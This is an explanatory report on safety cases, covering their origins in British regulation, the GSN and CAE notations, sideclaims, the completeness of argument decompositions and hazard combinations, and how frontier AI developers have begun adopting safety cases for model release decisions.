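# Safety cases as structured arguments: sideclaims, completeness and the treatment of residual doubt

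## Safety cases and what they are made of

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The system might be an offshore oil platform, a nuclear plant, a military aircraft, a tower block or, in the last few years, an AI model. The developer or operator usually writes the case for the people making a major decision, such as whether to start up the plant or release the model. The wider term "assurance case" also covers arguments of the same form about other properties, such as security and reliability.

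The definition requires someone to specify both "safe enough" and "a given setting". In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) list four things a case must contain: the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.) In their sketch of a case for an imaginary model, the objective is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million. The scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account, with an allowance for, among other things, a year of improvement in the prompts and software people use with it. Once actual progress uses up that allowance, the developer must write a new case. The developer bears the burden of proof throughout, because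 the reader presumes the system unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

### From rules to arguments

Until the mid-1970s, workplace safety in Britain relied on a mass of detailed rules that lawmakers had added in response to events over some 200 years, and the rules kept falling behind new technology. This account comes from *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), a talk from Adelard, a London consultancy that has shaped much of this field. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set the goal that work should be safe and left open how to achieve it. People can show that they followed a rule, but when they are given a goal they have to explain why what they did achieves it. Safety cases grew out of the need for that explanation.

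Accidents also did much to bring safety cases into regulation. Barrell (1992), then head of the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, observed that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government rethink their controls. His onshore example was the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough. The offshore accident was the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on a North Sea platform in July 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, recount that the first was for regulation to require operators to submit a safety case for each of their installations. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how those regulations put some of the inquiry's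 main recommendations into law.

Stroud's slides trace the concept to Cullen's report, which seems too late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the safety case's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, so the idea probably spread with the report rather than starting there. By the late 1990s, military systems, offshore oil, rail transport and nuclear power all had an explicit requirement for safety cases, according to Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*. After the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017, Britain also began to require what is in effect a safety case for higher-risk residential buildings, according to Stroud.

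According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the "structured safety case" of the 1970s introduced a requirement to explain how the design, together with the checks and tests made during development, would achieve safety. In the 1990s, engineers began to organise this argument around explicit claims and ground it in evidence. Nearly everything written about safety cases today, including the work on AI, assumes this later form.

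### A small argument tree

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the elements with an example from software testing. Suppose engineers want to show that software is reliable, and their main evidence is a large number of random tests, as in some safety cases for nuclear systems. The tests are worth little unless the testing was sound, so the safety case includes the claim "the test process is sound".

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is true or false. Under this one the engineers place three further claims:

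- the test oracle is sound (the oracle is whatever means they use to judge whether the outcome of a test is correct);
- the test procedure is sound;
- the software they tested is the software that will actually run.

These are subclaims, and the claim above them is their parent claim. The inference from the three subclaims to the parent, together with its written justification, is an argument step. Each subclaim also needs support. For the oracle, the engineers might point to records of its validation. Those records are evidence, which is a description of, or a pointer to, an observation or experiment. Evidence is different in kind from a claim, and a separate step has to argue that the observation supports the claim. A subclaim may instead rest on further subclaims, and those on others, until every branch reaches evidence.

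Drawn as a diagram, a safety case's argument looks roughly like a tree with the most general claim at the top. Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that one item of evidence or one subclaim can support several steps at once, so the structure is not strictly a tree, though it is still called one.

If all three subclaims about testing are true, the test process is more likely to be sound, but something that nobody listed might still have spoiled the tests. A step like this, whose premises make the parent claim more likely without guaranteeing it, is an inductive step. In a deductive step, the parent claim must be true if the premises are. Rushby gives an example from aviation. If an element of an aircraft is safe in the air, safe on the ground and safe in the transition between the two, and the aircraft has no other mode of operation, then the element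 is safe in every mode. A critic can dispute any of these four premises, but cannot accept them all and reject the conclusion.

The last of those premises, that no other mode exists, is a sideclaim, which is an extra premise stating the conditions under which an argument step holds. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a step or an item of evidence. For example, the engineers may have validated their oracle only against an older version of the software. A residual doubt is a defeater that the people responsible have examined and knowingly accepted without removing it.

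### GSN and CAE

Two notations for drawing such trees are in wide use. Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, came out of the University of York in the 1990s. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, is Adelard's. They use different names for much the same things:

| Element | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that is true or false | claim | goal |
| The move from premises to that statement | argument | strategy |
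| The data or results at the bottom | evidence | solution |

Bloomfield and Rushby follow CAE, except that they use "argument" for the whole tree and "argument step" for a single step within it, which avoids a good deal of confusion. The word "assumption" also causes confusion, because many writers, sometimes including Bloomfield and Rushby, use it for what this report calls a sideclaim. It is better to reserve the word for a claim that is used without supporting evidence and is labelled as an assumption.

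The two notations look different mainly in the shapes of their boxes and the direction of their arrows, but Rushby finds a larger difference in how people use them. CAE emphasizes the written justification of each step, which can be long, and its guidance deals with single steps. GSN emphasizes structure, so that a reader might understand the main point of an argument from the diagram alone, and its guidance consists of patterns for whole arguments. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft used a safety case in GSN.

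Rushby complained in 2015 that both notations leave some of their semantics undefined, or leave them to whichever software tool is used, and he gave the treatment of assumptions as one example. As a result, two readers can agree with the same diagram but understand it differently.

### Who writes one, and for what decision

Buhl and colleagues describe a three-stage process. The developer produces the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and decision-makers use it to make a "go/no go" choice about whether to build, deploy, buy or license the system. A regulator may be both reviewer and decision-maker. Independent auditors can also use the document. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry of approved cases so that oversight bodies can compare systems and trace changes between versions.

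In the older industries, work on the safety case begins before that decision and continues after it. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case is a through-life document, which engineers start when development begins and maintain until the system goes out of service. Some risk always remains, and a named person or body, the risk owner, has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The British standard for this decision is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the owner may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

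A checklist serves some of the same purposes and can work very well. Software on commercial airliners has long followed a guideline called DO-178C, which has 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby reported in 2015 that no serious airliner incident had been traced to faulty software, although some had come from faulty requirements that the software carried out correctly. He sees a problem when things change, because DO-178C is based on experience with earlier systems. Developers may use an alternative method if they explain why it meets the objectives, but DO-178C gives no explicit rationale for its own methods, so they have nothing to compare the alternative against. A safety case makes that rationale explicit, so others can challenge it.

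Test results fall short for a related reason. If a developer reports that a new model failed every test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, that is useful, but it leaves open whether the tests were hard enough and whether someone with better tools could get more out of the model. Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case must argue for an outcome (the system does not pose unacceptable risk) and explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. A developer that has set its own capability thresholds must therefore justify them as well as show that the model stays below them.

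A safety argument gives no protection if nobody thinks it through. The standard example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the official review, listed the failures behind the crash in a speech. Fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees in the bottom of the fuselage, and leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. He also listed the aircraft's safety case, which the Ministry of Defence had outsourced in 2004–5 and which produced a large amount of paper. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Nobody seems to know how common it is. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though practitioners mostly believe that they do.

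### Safety cases for AI

AI developers and government institutes turned to safety cases in 2024, largely because the alternatives suited AI poorly. An aircraft maker can check its product against a design specification, but the developer of a large AI model finds out what the model can do after training it, as Lee and colleagues stress. There is therefore no full specification to check against, and a fixed list of required tests would soon be out of date. With a safety case, the developer, who knows the system best, chooses the methods but must give an explicit argument that outsiders can check for gaps. Companies had also begun to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one requires, and they needed to justify the claim that following these policies keeps risk acceptable. The UK government's AI Security Institute started a research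 programme on safety cases in 2024 and has since published sketches and templates for them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their frameworks.

Assurance engineers have some reservations about this work. Feakins and colleagues object that most of it justifies a finished model just before release, on the grounds that testers found nothing alarming in it. They point out that aerospace engineers call an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that test flights are one part of the support. If AI developers adopt the name without the practice, the record of safety cases in other industries is no longer a reason to trust theirs. That seems logically right, but it is harder to say how much of the older practice can carry over to systems that nobody designs line by line. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods to be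 difficult to apply.

As of late November 2026, AI developers appear to use safety cases voluntarily. British law has required offshore operators to submit them since the 1990s, and carmakers have an international safety standard to follow, but early in 2026 Feakins and colleagues found no comparable regulation or standards for frontier AI. New laws do apply to AI developers, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

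The clearest sign of use also comes from OpenAI, whose *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that it has introduced safety cases among other new processes. A model now needs a safety review to pass from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before public release. Seven weeks earlier, in guidelines for training, the company was still calling safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee the new reviews, so author, reviewer and decision-maker all belong to one organisation. This is typical of the industry. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, from the same month, found that much of the testing still happens inside the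 companies that build the models.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Like a safety case, this would put the burden of proof on developers, but so far the proposal is an invitation to other companies and binds none of them.

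## The conditions an argument step depends on

In the testing example, a sound oracle, a sound procedure and the right software support the claim that the test process is sound but do not guarantee it, so the step is inductive. Bloomfield and Rushby make it deductive by adding a sideclaim that nothing else threatens the soundness of the testing. Anyone who accepts the three premises and the sideclaim must also accept that the test process is sound.

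The sideclaim is much easier to write than to support. Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence for it of the kind that hazard analysis provides (hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways in which a system could cause harm). A list from another source suggests why they are right to ask. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, name six ways in which testing can mislead:

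- the test cases fail to capture the safety requirements;
- the tests cover too little of the software;
- the oracle is faulty;
- the testers do not follow the procedure;
- they test a different version by mistake;
- the results suffer corruption between collection and analysis.

The faulty oracle, the careless testers and the wrong version correspond fairly well to the three subclaims. On a generous reading, "the test procedure is sound" might also include the test cases and the coverage. But corrupted results do not seem to fit any of the three, so the sideclaim looks false as it stands and the engineers need a fourth subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby would probably not object, since they expect a full account of sound testing to need several more subclaims than their illustration has.

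This kind of criticism only makes sense if the lines in the diagram have a logical meaning. In some early assurance cases, the lines only showed how the case for a parent claim was divided into smaller cases, like a table of contents, and authors took no position on whether the smaller cases were enough. On the modern reading, the author must declare each step deductive or inductive and put any further condition that a deductive step needs in the sideclaim.

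### The logical form

Let S be the sideclaim, C the statement that all the subclaims are true, and P the parent claim. The arrow means "if … then". Bloomfield and Rushby write the step as

S → (C → P)

For the testing example, this means: if nothing else threatens the testing, then, if the three conditions hold, the test process is sound. The formula is equivalent to

(S and C) → P

In classical logic, an "if … then" statement is false exactly when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. The first formula is therefore false exactly when S is true and "C → P" is false, which means that S and C are true and P is false. The second formula is false in the same case, so the two are equivalent.

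In the first formula, the sideclaim permits the inference from subclaims to parent, while in the second it is another premise. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, conclude that a sideclaim is conceptually separate from the other subclaims but logically no different. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call the distinction "methodological rather than logical". Listing the sideclaim among the ordinary premises would leave the argument just as valid.

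### Why keep the sideclaim separate?

Their main reason is that such conditions are often the largest source of residual doubt, so reviewers should be able to find and examine them directly.

An example from the 2025 report shows how a reviewer could otherwise miss such a condition. Engineers want to show that some software contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run in operation, such as leftover debugging routines. Faults have sometimes activated such code, with unpredictable results. Their evidence is that the tests achieved high structural coverage, which measures how thoroughly the tests exercised the program's logic. The inference holds only if they measured coverage on the executable object code, which is what the computer runs, rather than on the source code that programmers write.

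Suppose the engineers measured coverage on the source code instead of the object code. The subclaim that the tests achieved the required coverage is still true, and the records still support it. A reviewer could check the subclaim and everything beneath it without finding a mistake. Only the sideclaim, that the engineers measured coverage on object code, is false. This is fairly typical, because the subclaims contain the substance of the argument and the sideclaim concerns whether that substance is relevant to the parent claim, so one can be false while the other is true.

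A team that reuses a standard argument can also mark certain sideclaims as preconditions and check them first. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a method for showing that requirements are correct, which works only if the requirements are written in Honeywell's CLEAR notation. A team that uses another notation would then learn, before building the rest of the argument, that the method doesn't apply.

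During development, an author who suspects a gap but can't yet identify it can also write a placeholder sideclaim stating that something is missing. The placeholder makes the step nominally deductive but adds no support for the parent claim. Because it has no evidence under it, it remains visible as unfinished work.

Sometimes a claim doesn't make sense without its sideclaim. If a claim contains the fraction x/y, someone has to establish that y is not zero. They may do this once and then rely on it in many places.

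The distinction between subclaims and sideclaims also affects how Bloomfield and Rushby estimate confidence. They combine confidence in the subclaims in different ways for different steps, but they count doubt about the sideclaim against the step as a whole.

### When a sideclaim turns out to be false

Suppose a reviewer shows that the network carrying the test results can corrupt them. The sideclaim is then false, because there is a fourth threat. The engineers have lost their proof that the testing was sound, but it may still have been sound, because the network may not have corrupted any results that week.

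The premises "if A then B" and "A is false" don't establish whether B is true, and concluding from them that B is false is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. If it is raining, the street is wet, but on a dry day the street may be wet because someone has washed it.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. In an ordinary reasoning step, the parent claim counts as true when the sideclaim and all the subclaims are true. Otherwise it counts as unsupported, even if one of them is false. The parent is a premise of the step above, so that step's parent becomes unsupported too, and so on to the top of the tree. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe the same effect in an AI safety case, where an unresolved objection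 removes support from every claim above the one it affects. Any probability that an assessor had assigned to those higher claims becomes meaningless, though probabilities elsewhere in the argument may still be meaningful.

The same rule applies to a false subclaim, which does not by itself make the parent claim false. If the oracle is unsound, the test process is probably unsound too, but that conclusion relies on the further fact that testing cannot be sound without a sound oracle. The argument step does not include this fact, because it states only that the conditions are jointly sufficient for soundness, not that each is necessary. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the subclaims, given the sideclaim, are sometimes equivalent to the parent, and that it would then be legitimate to pass "false" upwards. Their software does not do this because it does not interpret the wording of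 claims.

An unsupported top claim should block deployment just as a false one would, because the developer has the burden of proof. Bloomfield and colleagues add that if the top claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", then finding it unsupported amounts to finding it false. The difference between "false" and "unsupported" matters more for deciding what to fix. If the top claim is false, the system is unsafe and somebody has to change it. If the claim is only unsupported, repairing the argument may be enough, for instance by adding a subclaim about corrupted results and checking the network's logs.

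### Six kinds of step

The kind of inference determines what the sideclaim needs to cover. Assurance 2.0 permits only a few kinds, called building blocks. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived them in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* from an empirical analysis of how real cases were structured. The restriction is meant to help people who write cases, because free-form arguments present them with a bewildering number of choices. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, October 2024) lists five blocks, and Bloomfield and Rushby's report of December 2025 adds a sixth, the exact defeater.

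| Kind of step | What goes in | What comes out | Typical sideclaim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Two or more subclaims, usually one for each item on a list | A claim about the whole | The list is complete, and the property carries over from the items to the whole | The system is safe because it copes with hazard 1, with hazard 2, and with both at once |
| Substitution | One subclaim, about some property of some description of the system | A claim about another property or another description | The two descriptions match, or the method that links the two properties applies here | The software has no unreachable code because the tests achieved the required coverage |
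| Concretion | One precise subclaim | A vaguer claim | The precise wording captures what matters in the vague one | The software is correct because it satisfies its high-level requirements |
| Calculation | Two or more subclaims, often about quantities | A claim about a value that follows by computation or proof | The formula or method is valid for this system | The vehicle stops within four seconds because it detects an obstacle within one and brakes within three |
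| Evidence incorporation | One or more items of evidence | A claim about what someone measured | The evidence is genuine, and sound methods produced it | The software passed 5,000 tests in a row because the test report records this |
| Exact defeater | One claim | The negation of that claim | Usually none, but the two claims must be exact opposites | The oracle is sound because the claim "the oracle is unsound" is false |

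In a typical case, the steps near the top are concretions, which replace general claims with precise ones. Substitutions then connect claims about abstract descriptions of the system to claims about its implementation, and evidence incorporation comes at the bottom. Decompositions and calculations appear wherever the argument branches. The 2022 report allows a branch to end in a calculation instead of evidence, but only as an exception.

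Concretion's sideclaim can fail badly, even though concretion looks like the most harmless of the six because it seems only to tidy up the wording. If "correct" becomes "satisfies its high-level requirements", somebody has to show that the requirements themselves are right. In the airliner incidents caused by faulty requirements, the precise subclaim was true, but the vague parent claim, which is the one passengers care about, was false.

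Substitution is the most flexible kind. In general it goes from property A of model P to property B of model Q, where a "model" is any description of the system from some point of view and at some level of detail. Usually only the property or the model changes. For example, an engineer might argue that the high-level requirements are correct because the detailed requirements derived from them are correct. Only the model changes here, so the engineer has to show that the two sets of requirements are equivalent, by tracing each item from one to the other or by formal proof. In the unreachable-code example, the model stays the same and the property changes from coverage to absence of unreachable code. The justification then comes from an established theory of testing, and the sideclaim states that the theory's conditions hold.

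According to *Trusta* (2023), a calculation step applies when someone can compute or prove some value in the claim. The risk is that the formula is wrong for the system even though the arithmetic is right. In the vehicle example, adding one second to three is correct only if braking starts as soon as detection ends. An engineer who forgot a half-second delay between the two would get a wrong answer from two true subclaims, so the sideclaim has to rule out such delays.

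Evidence incorporation is designed to yield only a claim about what someone measured. A later step, usually a substitution, argues for what the measurement means. The sideclaim for evidence incorporation typically concerns the origin of the evidence. For test results, Bloomfield and Rushby want it to cover whether the testers used the real software, whether the oracle and measuring equipment were trustworthy, and whether the procedure was sound and the testers followed it. These are roughly the subclaims of the original testing example. The argument in that example, which ends in "the test process is sound", can therefore support a sideclaim in a larger case, where its parent claim entitles the engineers to rely on the test results. In general, the parent claim of one step can be either a subclaim or a sideclaim of another, so a sideclaim can have a whole tree of argument beneath it.

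An exact defeater is the exact negation of a claim. For example, the author sets "the oracle is unsound" against "the oracle is sound" and investigates the negative claim. If the negative claim proves false, the positive claim is true. If it proves true, the positive claim is false, and if the investigation is inconclusive, the positive claim remains unsupported. An exact defeater can therefore pass "false" up the tree, which decomposition, substitution, concretion and calculation ordinarily cannot do. Checking that two claims are exact negations is not trivial when they are written in ordinary English. Bloomfield and colleagues leave it to the author to mark one claim as the exact negation of another. The step is mainly useful to people who prefer to build a safety case by refuting every reason they can think of why the system might be unsafe.

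The kinds of step also differ in how easily an author can repair them. When a reviewer finds a missing premise in a decomposition, the author adds another subclaim. Substitution and concretion steps take only one subclaim, so the author inserts an extra step above or below instead. Inserting it above leaves the existing argument unchanged, but readers must then understand that this argument supports only a weakened version of its original claim. The author can also strengthen the sideclaim, and the evidence for it, to cover the objection.

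### Toulmin's warrants and rebuttals

Other ways of writing arguments also need a place for conditions such as "nothing else threatens the testing". Many draw on the work of the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who published *The Uses of Argument* in 1958. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, credit his ideas with inspiring both GSN and CAE.

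In Toulmin's best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so, presumably, he is a British subject. The warrant is the rule behind the inference, that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The laws that make the rule true are its backing. A rebuttal is an exception that would block the conclusion, for example that both of Harry's parents were foreigners or that he has become an American citizen.

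In the testing example, the warrant is that testing is generally sound if it uses a sound oracle, a sound procedure and the right software. The backing is what engineers know about testing that supports this rule. A rebuttal might be "unless something corrupted the results". The sideclaim is roughly that no rebuttal applies.

Rebuttals are usefully concrete, and a reader who sees one written down may well think of another. But Toulmin's "presumably" lets the conclusion stand until somebody finds an exception, and an author who uses his layout does not have to argue that the list of exceptions is complete. This seems reasonable for Harry's nationality. It is less suitable for a safety case, where the developer is supposed to have looked for exceptions before asking anyone to accept the conclusion.

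Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the word "warrant", but they have changed how they use it. In 2022 they wrote of a "side-claim or warrant", treating the two as the same. In the 2025 report, the warrant is the justification for the step, and the sideclaim states the conditions under which that justification applies. The later usage is closer to Toulmin's and probably clearer.

### Context, assumptions and justifications in GSN

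In GSN, an author can attach three kinds of supplementary node to the main argument. A context node gives background, such as a description of the system or a reference to a document. An assumption node contains a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification node gives the reason for choosing a strategy.

Hawkins and colleagues draw a simple example in which the top goal is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. The strategy is to argue over all hazards, and the goals beneath it are that hazard 1 and hazard 2 have been mitigated. They place a context node, "Hazard list", beside the strategy, along with an assumption node stating that all hazards are completely and correctly identified.

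This diagram at least shows the completeness condition, but offers no support for it. Engineers usually have some evidence that their hazard list is complete, such as records of who did the hazard analysis and by what method. If the condition appears as an assumption, the argument has no place for that evidence, and a reviewer may suppose that nobody intended to provide any.

The context node is easier to overlook because it seems only to point to a document. Hawkins and colleagues observe that an author who cites a list in this way implicitly asserts that it is the right list for this system in this setting. Without the assumption node, the completeness of the list would rest on this implicit assertion alone.

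GSN also treats the effects of an objection less formally. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, it has no value corresponding to "unsupported", so experts have to judge how much of the argument a successful objection undermines. An expert may judge this correctly, but may also commit the fallacy of denying the antecedent, or fail to notice that a failed condition low in the diagram affects the top goal.

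### A separate argument for confidence

Hawkins and colleagues propose a different arrangement, in which the developer writes two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and the risks from its hazards. The confidence argument explains why readers should trust the safety argument. The two meet at assurance claim points, which appear in the diagram as small black rectangles on the links between nodes. There are three types:

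- On a link between a parent claim and its strategy or subclaims, the confidence argument shows why the subclaims are sufficient.
- On a link to a context node, it shows why the context is appropriate and trustworthy.
- On a link to evidence, it shows why the evidence is adequate for the claim and can be trusted.

For each assertion, the author has to give grounds for believing it, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, and explain why these gaps are too small to cause concern. Looking for gaps can be useful in itself, because evidence nobody has collected might be unfavourable. For example, if no one has analysed a program for infinite loops, a reviewer can ask how likely such an analysis would be to find one.

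Hawkins and colleagues separate the two kinds of argument for readability. They think mixing them produces a large, rambling argument that includes material "just in case" and lacks necessary parts because nobody notices they are missing. They move statements about how well somebody performed the hazard analysis out of the safety argument because those statements are not about the system. Readers can then follow, without interruption, how the designers dealt with each hazard.

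It is not always clear which claim point should carry a particular doubt. If there might be a third hazard, the two goals about hazards 1 and 2 may not be sufficient, which is a doubt about the inference. The hazard list may also be wrong, which is a doubt about the context. An author could reasonably put the argument for completeness at either claim point, or could leave it out of both by assuming at each that the other covers it. With a sideclaim, the author has a single statement to support.

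A more serious risk is that someone reads the safety argument without the confidence argument. The safety argument looks complete on its own, and the goals above a black rectangle look the same even if the confidence argument there is weak or unfinished. In Assurance 2.0, an unsupported sideclaim leaves the parent claim and everything above it unsupported, so the weakness is visible at the top. But a large case with every condition drawn into the main tree may be so hard to read that reviewers still miss problems.

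The idea has lasted. The third version of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) added claim points to the notation. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends the scheme with "operational claim points", which link the design argument to separate arguments about safety in operation.

### The justification in ISO/IEC 15026

ISO/IEC 15026 is the international standard for systems and software assurance. As McGeorge and Glomsrud describe the standard, an inference derives a conclusion from a list of premises within a specified context, and its validity is expressed in a justification. Confidence in the conclusion depends on confidence in the premises and on the validity of the inference.

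McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the Norwegian assurance company DNV, argue that this removes the need for a separate confidence argument. If readers have good reason to trust the premises and the justification, they already have good reason to trust the conclusion. They also hold that a conclusion's validity is undefined until someone states a justification. The advantage is that every step must come with a reason, which the reader finds next to it.

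A justification can still hide missing evidence, because it is usually a passage of prose, and one passage may rely on several conditions, only some of which have evidence. In the testing example, an author might write that the three subclaims suffice because the team followed an established testing method. A reader could easily accept this without asking whether the method covers the storage of results.

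Assurance 2.0 only partly avoids this problem. Each of its steps also has a prose justification, which its software treats as sound until someone attaches an objection. People must still judge whether the subclaims and the sideclaim entail the parent claim. The sideclaim helps only to the extent that the author has moved the conditions out of the prose and into claims that others can check.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, now argues that improving the process of building safety cases would help current practice more than new notations and tools. This seems plausible for sideclaims too, because engineers can use any of these notations to state that there are only three threats to their tests, even if they have not looked for a fourth.

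## When a list of subclaims is complete

The sideclaim that nothing else threatens the tests is a claim about a list, as are the sideclaims of most decompositions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) name two conditions that make a decomposition deductive, and they want evidence for both. Completeness means that the list leaves out no case the parent claim covers, and distribution means that a property belongs to the whole if it belongs to each part.

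### What the logic requires

Let H be the set of all the hazards of a system, and let the parent claim be that the system controls every hazard in H. The subclaims are that it controls h1, that it controls h2, and so on up to hn. The step is deductive only if H contains nothing else:

H ⊆ {h1, h2, …, hn}

The symbol ⊆ means that every member of the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

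Suppose a pump gives a patient a drug through a drip. It can deliver too much, deliver too little, or let air into the line. The engineers list only the first two hazards and control both perfectly. Both subclaims are true, but the parent claim that the pump is safe is false because nothing keeps the air out, and more evidence about doses would not change that.

The items on a real list are often whole classes of hazards. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give the condition for this more general case, using a template from earlier work by Viger. The parent claim is that everything in a set S has some property P. Each subclaim is that everything in a smaller set, X1, X2 and so on, has P. The step is deductive if

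S ⊆ X1 ∪ X2 ∪ … ∪ Xn

where ∪ joins sets together. The proof is short. Take any member of S. By the condition, it belongs to at least one of the smaller sets, and the subclaim about that set shows that it has P. Since this works for any member of S, everything in S has P.

The smaller sets may overlap. If the pump's engineers group hazards into "software faults" and "overdoses", an overdose caused by a software fault belongs to both classes, and either subclaim covers it. The list may also include hazards that the pump doesn't have, which wastes effort but leaves no gap.

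Bloomfield and Rushby often ask for subclaims that are disjoint as well as complete. In their summary of October 2024, they give "subclaims partition parent claim" as a typical sideclaim, and a partition has no overlaps. In their report of December 2025, they label the sideclaim of such a step with the question "are these disjoint and complete?" The deduction needs only completeness, but overlap matters when an assessor gives each class a share of the total risk and adds up the shares. If software faults carry 60% of the pump's risk and overdoses carry 50%, the shares come to 110%, because the assessor has counted some overdoses twice.

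### Parts and wholes

The proof above works because the parent claim is about every member of a set. "The system is safe" does not have this form, and engineers who split it over components c1 to cn need a further premise:

(c1 is safe and c2 is safe and … and cn is safe) → the system is safe

This is the distribution condition. Some properties meet it easily. For example, a device contains no lead if none of its parts contains lead, as long as the list of parts includes the solder. Safety often doesn't meet it. If two electric heaters each draw 10 amps, each is safe by itself on a circuit that can carry 16, but together they overload it. The list of heaters is complete, so a reviewer who checked only for missing items would find no mistake.

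The engineers can repair this argument by adding a subclaim about the whole, such as that a switch prevents both heaters from running at once. They can also choose a property that can be added, such as current. If each heater draws at most 8 amps, the two together draw at most 16. The step is then a calculation, and its sideclaim is that nothing else uses the circuit, which is again a claim that a list is complete.

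### Combinations of hazards

A similar problem arises when each item on the list is a hazard. In the December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby decide that an argument over two hazards needs three subclaims, rather than the two that seem enough at first: one for hazard 1 alone, one for hazard 2 alone, and one for both together. They add that there might be further cases, such as a second instance of a hazard arriving while the system is still dealing with the first.

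Cases in which hazards occur together are easy to miss because the list of hazards is complete, even though the list of situations is not. If the subclaim about hazard 1 is based on tests in which nothing else went wrong, it covers only the situations in which hazard 1 occurs alone.

The number of situations grows quickly. Each of n hazards is either present or absent, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, and one of those is the situation with no hazard at all. This leaves 2ⁿ − 1:

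| Hazards | Non-empty combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

These figures ignore the order in which hazards arrive and any repeats, so the true number of situations is higher.

Writing 1,023 subclaims is impractical, so engineers have to cover the combinations another way. They might strengthen each subclaim to "the system controls this hazard whatever else is happening". Ten such subclaims would cover every combination, unless some combination causes a harm that none of its hazards causes alone, as the two heaters do. But each stronger subclaim needs much more evidence, because the engineers can no longer test one hazard at a time.

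They might instead limit how many hazards can occur together. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby mention a system designed to tolerate two faults, whose designers have good reasons to think that this is enough for any expected mission. With ten hazards, such a limit leaves 10 single hazards and 45 pairs to argue about. Leaving out the other 968 combinations depends on the claim that three or more hazards will not coincide. That claim is easy to support if the hazards are independent. If each occurs on one day in a hundred, three particular hazards will coincide on about one day in a million. But a flood or a power cut could set off several hazards at once, which would make the calculation invalid. I expect the assumption of independence to be the weak point of many such arguments.

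### Lists that someone can check

Some lists are closed, meaning that engineers can check the subclaims item by item against a master copy, such as a parts list or a signed-off requirements document. Lists of a system's hazards, or of the ways people might misuse it, are open because no master copy exists.

For closed lists, a computer can do much of the checking. Murphy and colleagues want to show that a device with several alarm states always reaches a safe state after an alarm. A query collects the alarm states from a model of the device, and the argument has one subclaim for each state returned, three in their example. They also require support for the claims that the query describes exactly the alarm states and that the query software returns exactly the states that match. If a later version of the device has a fourth alarm state, the engineers can run the query again and see that a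 subclaim is missing. This may be the main practical benefit, since a list that was complete when written can easily become outdated as the design changes.

An argument can sometimes cover a large number of combinations. A product with n optional features can have up to 2ⁿ variants. Murphy and colleagues develop a single argument that covers all the variants of such a product, and they demonstrate it on a family of medical devices. This works because their models define which features exist and which parts of the product each one affects. Engineers rarely have a comparable model of how ten hazards interact.

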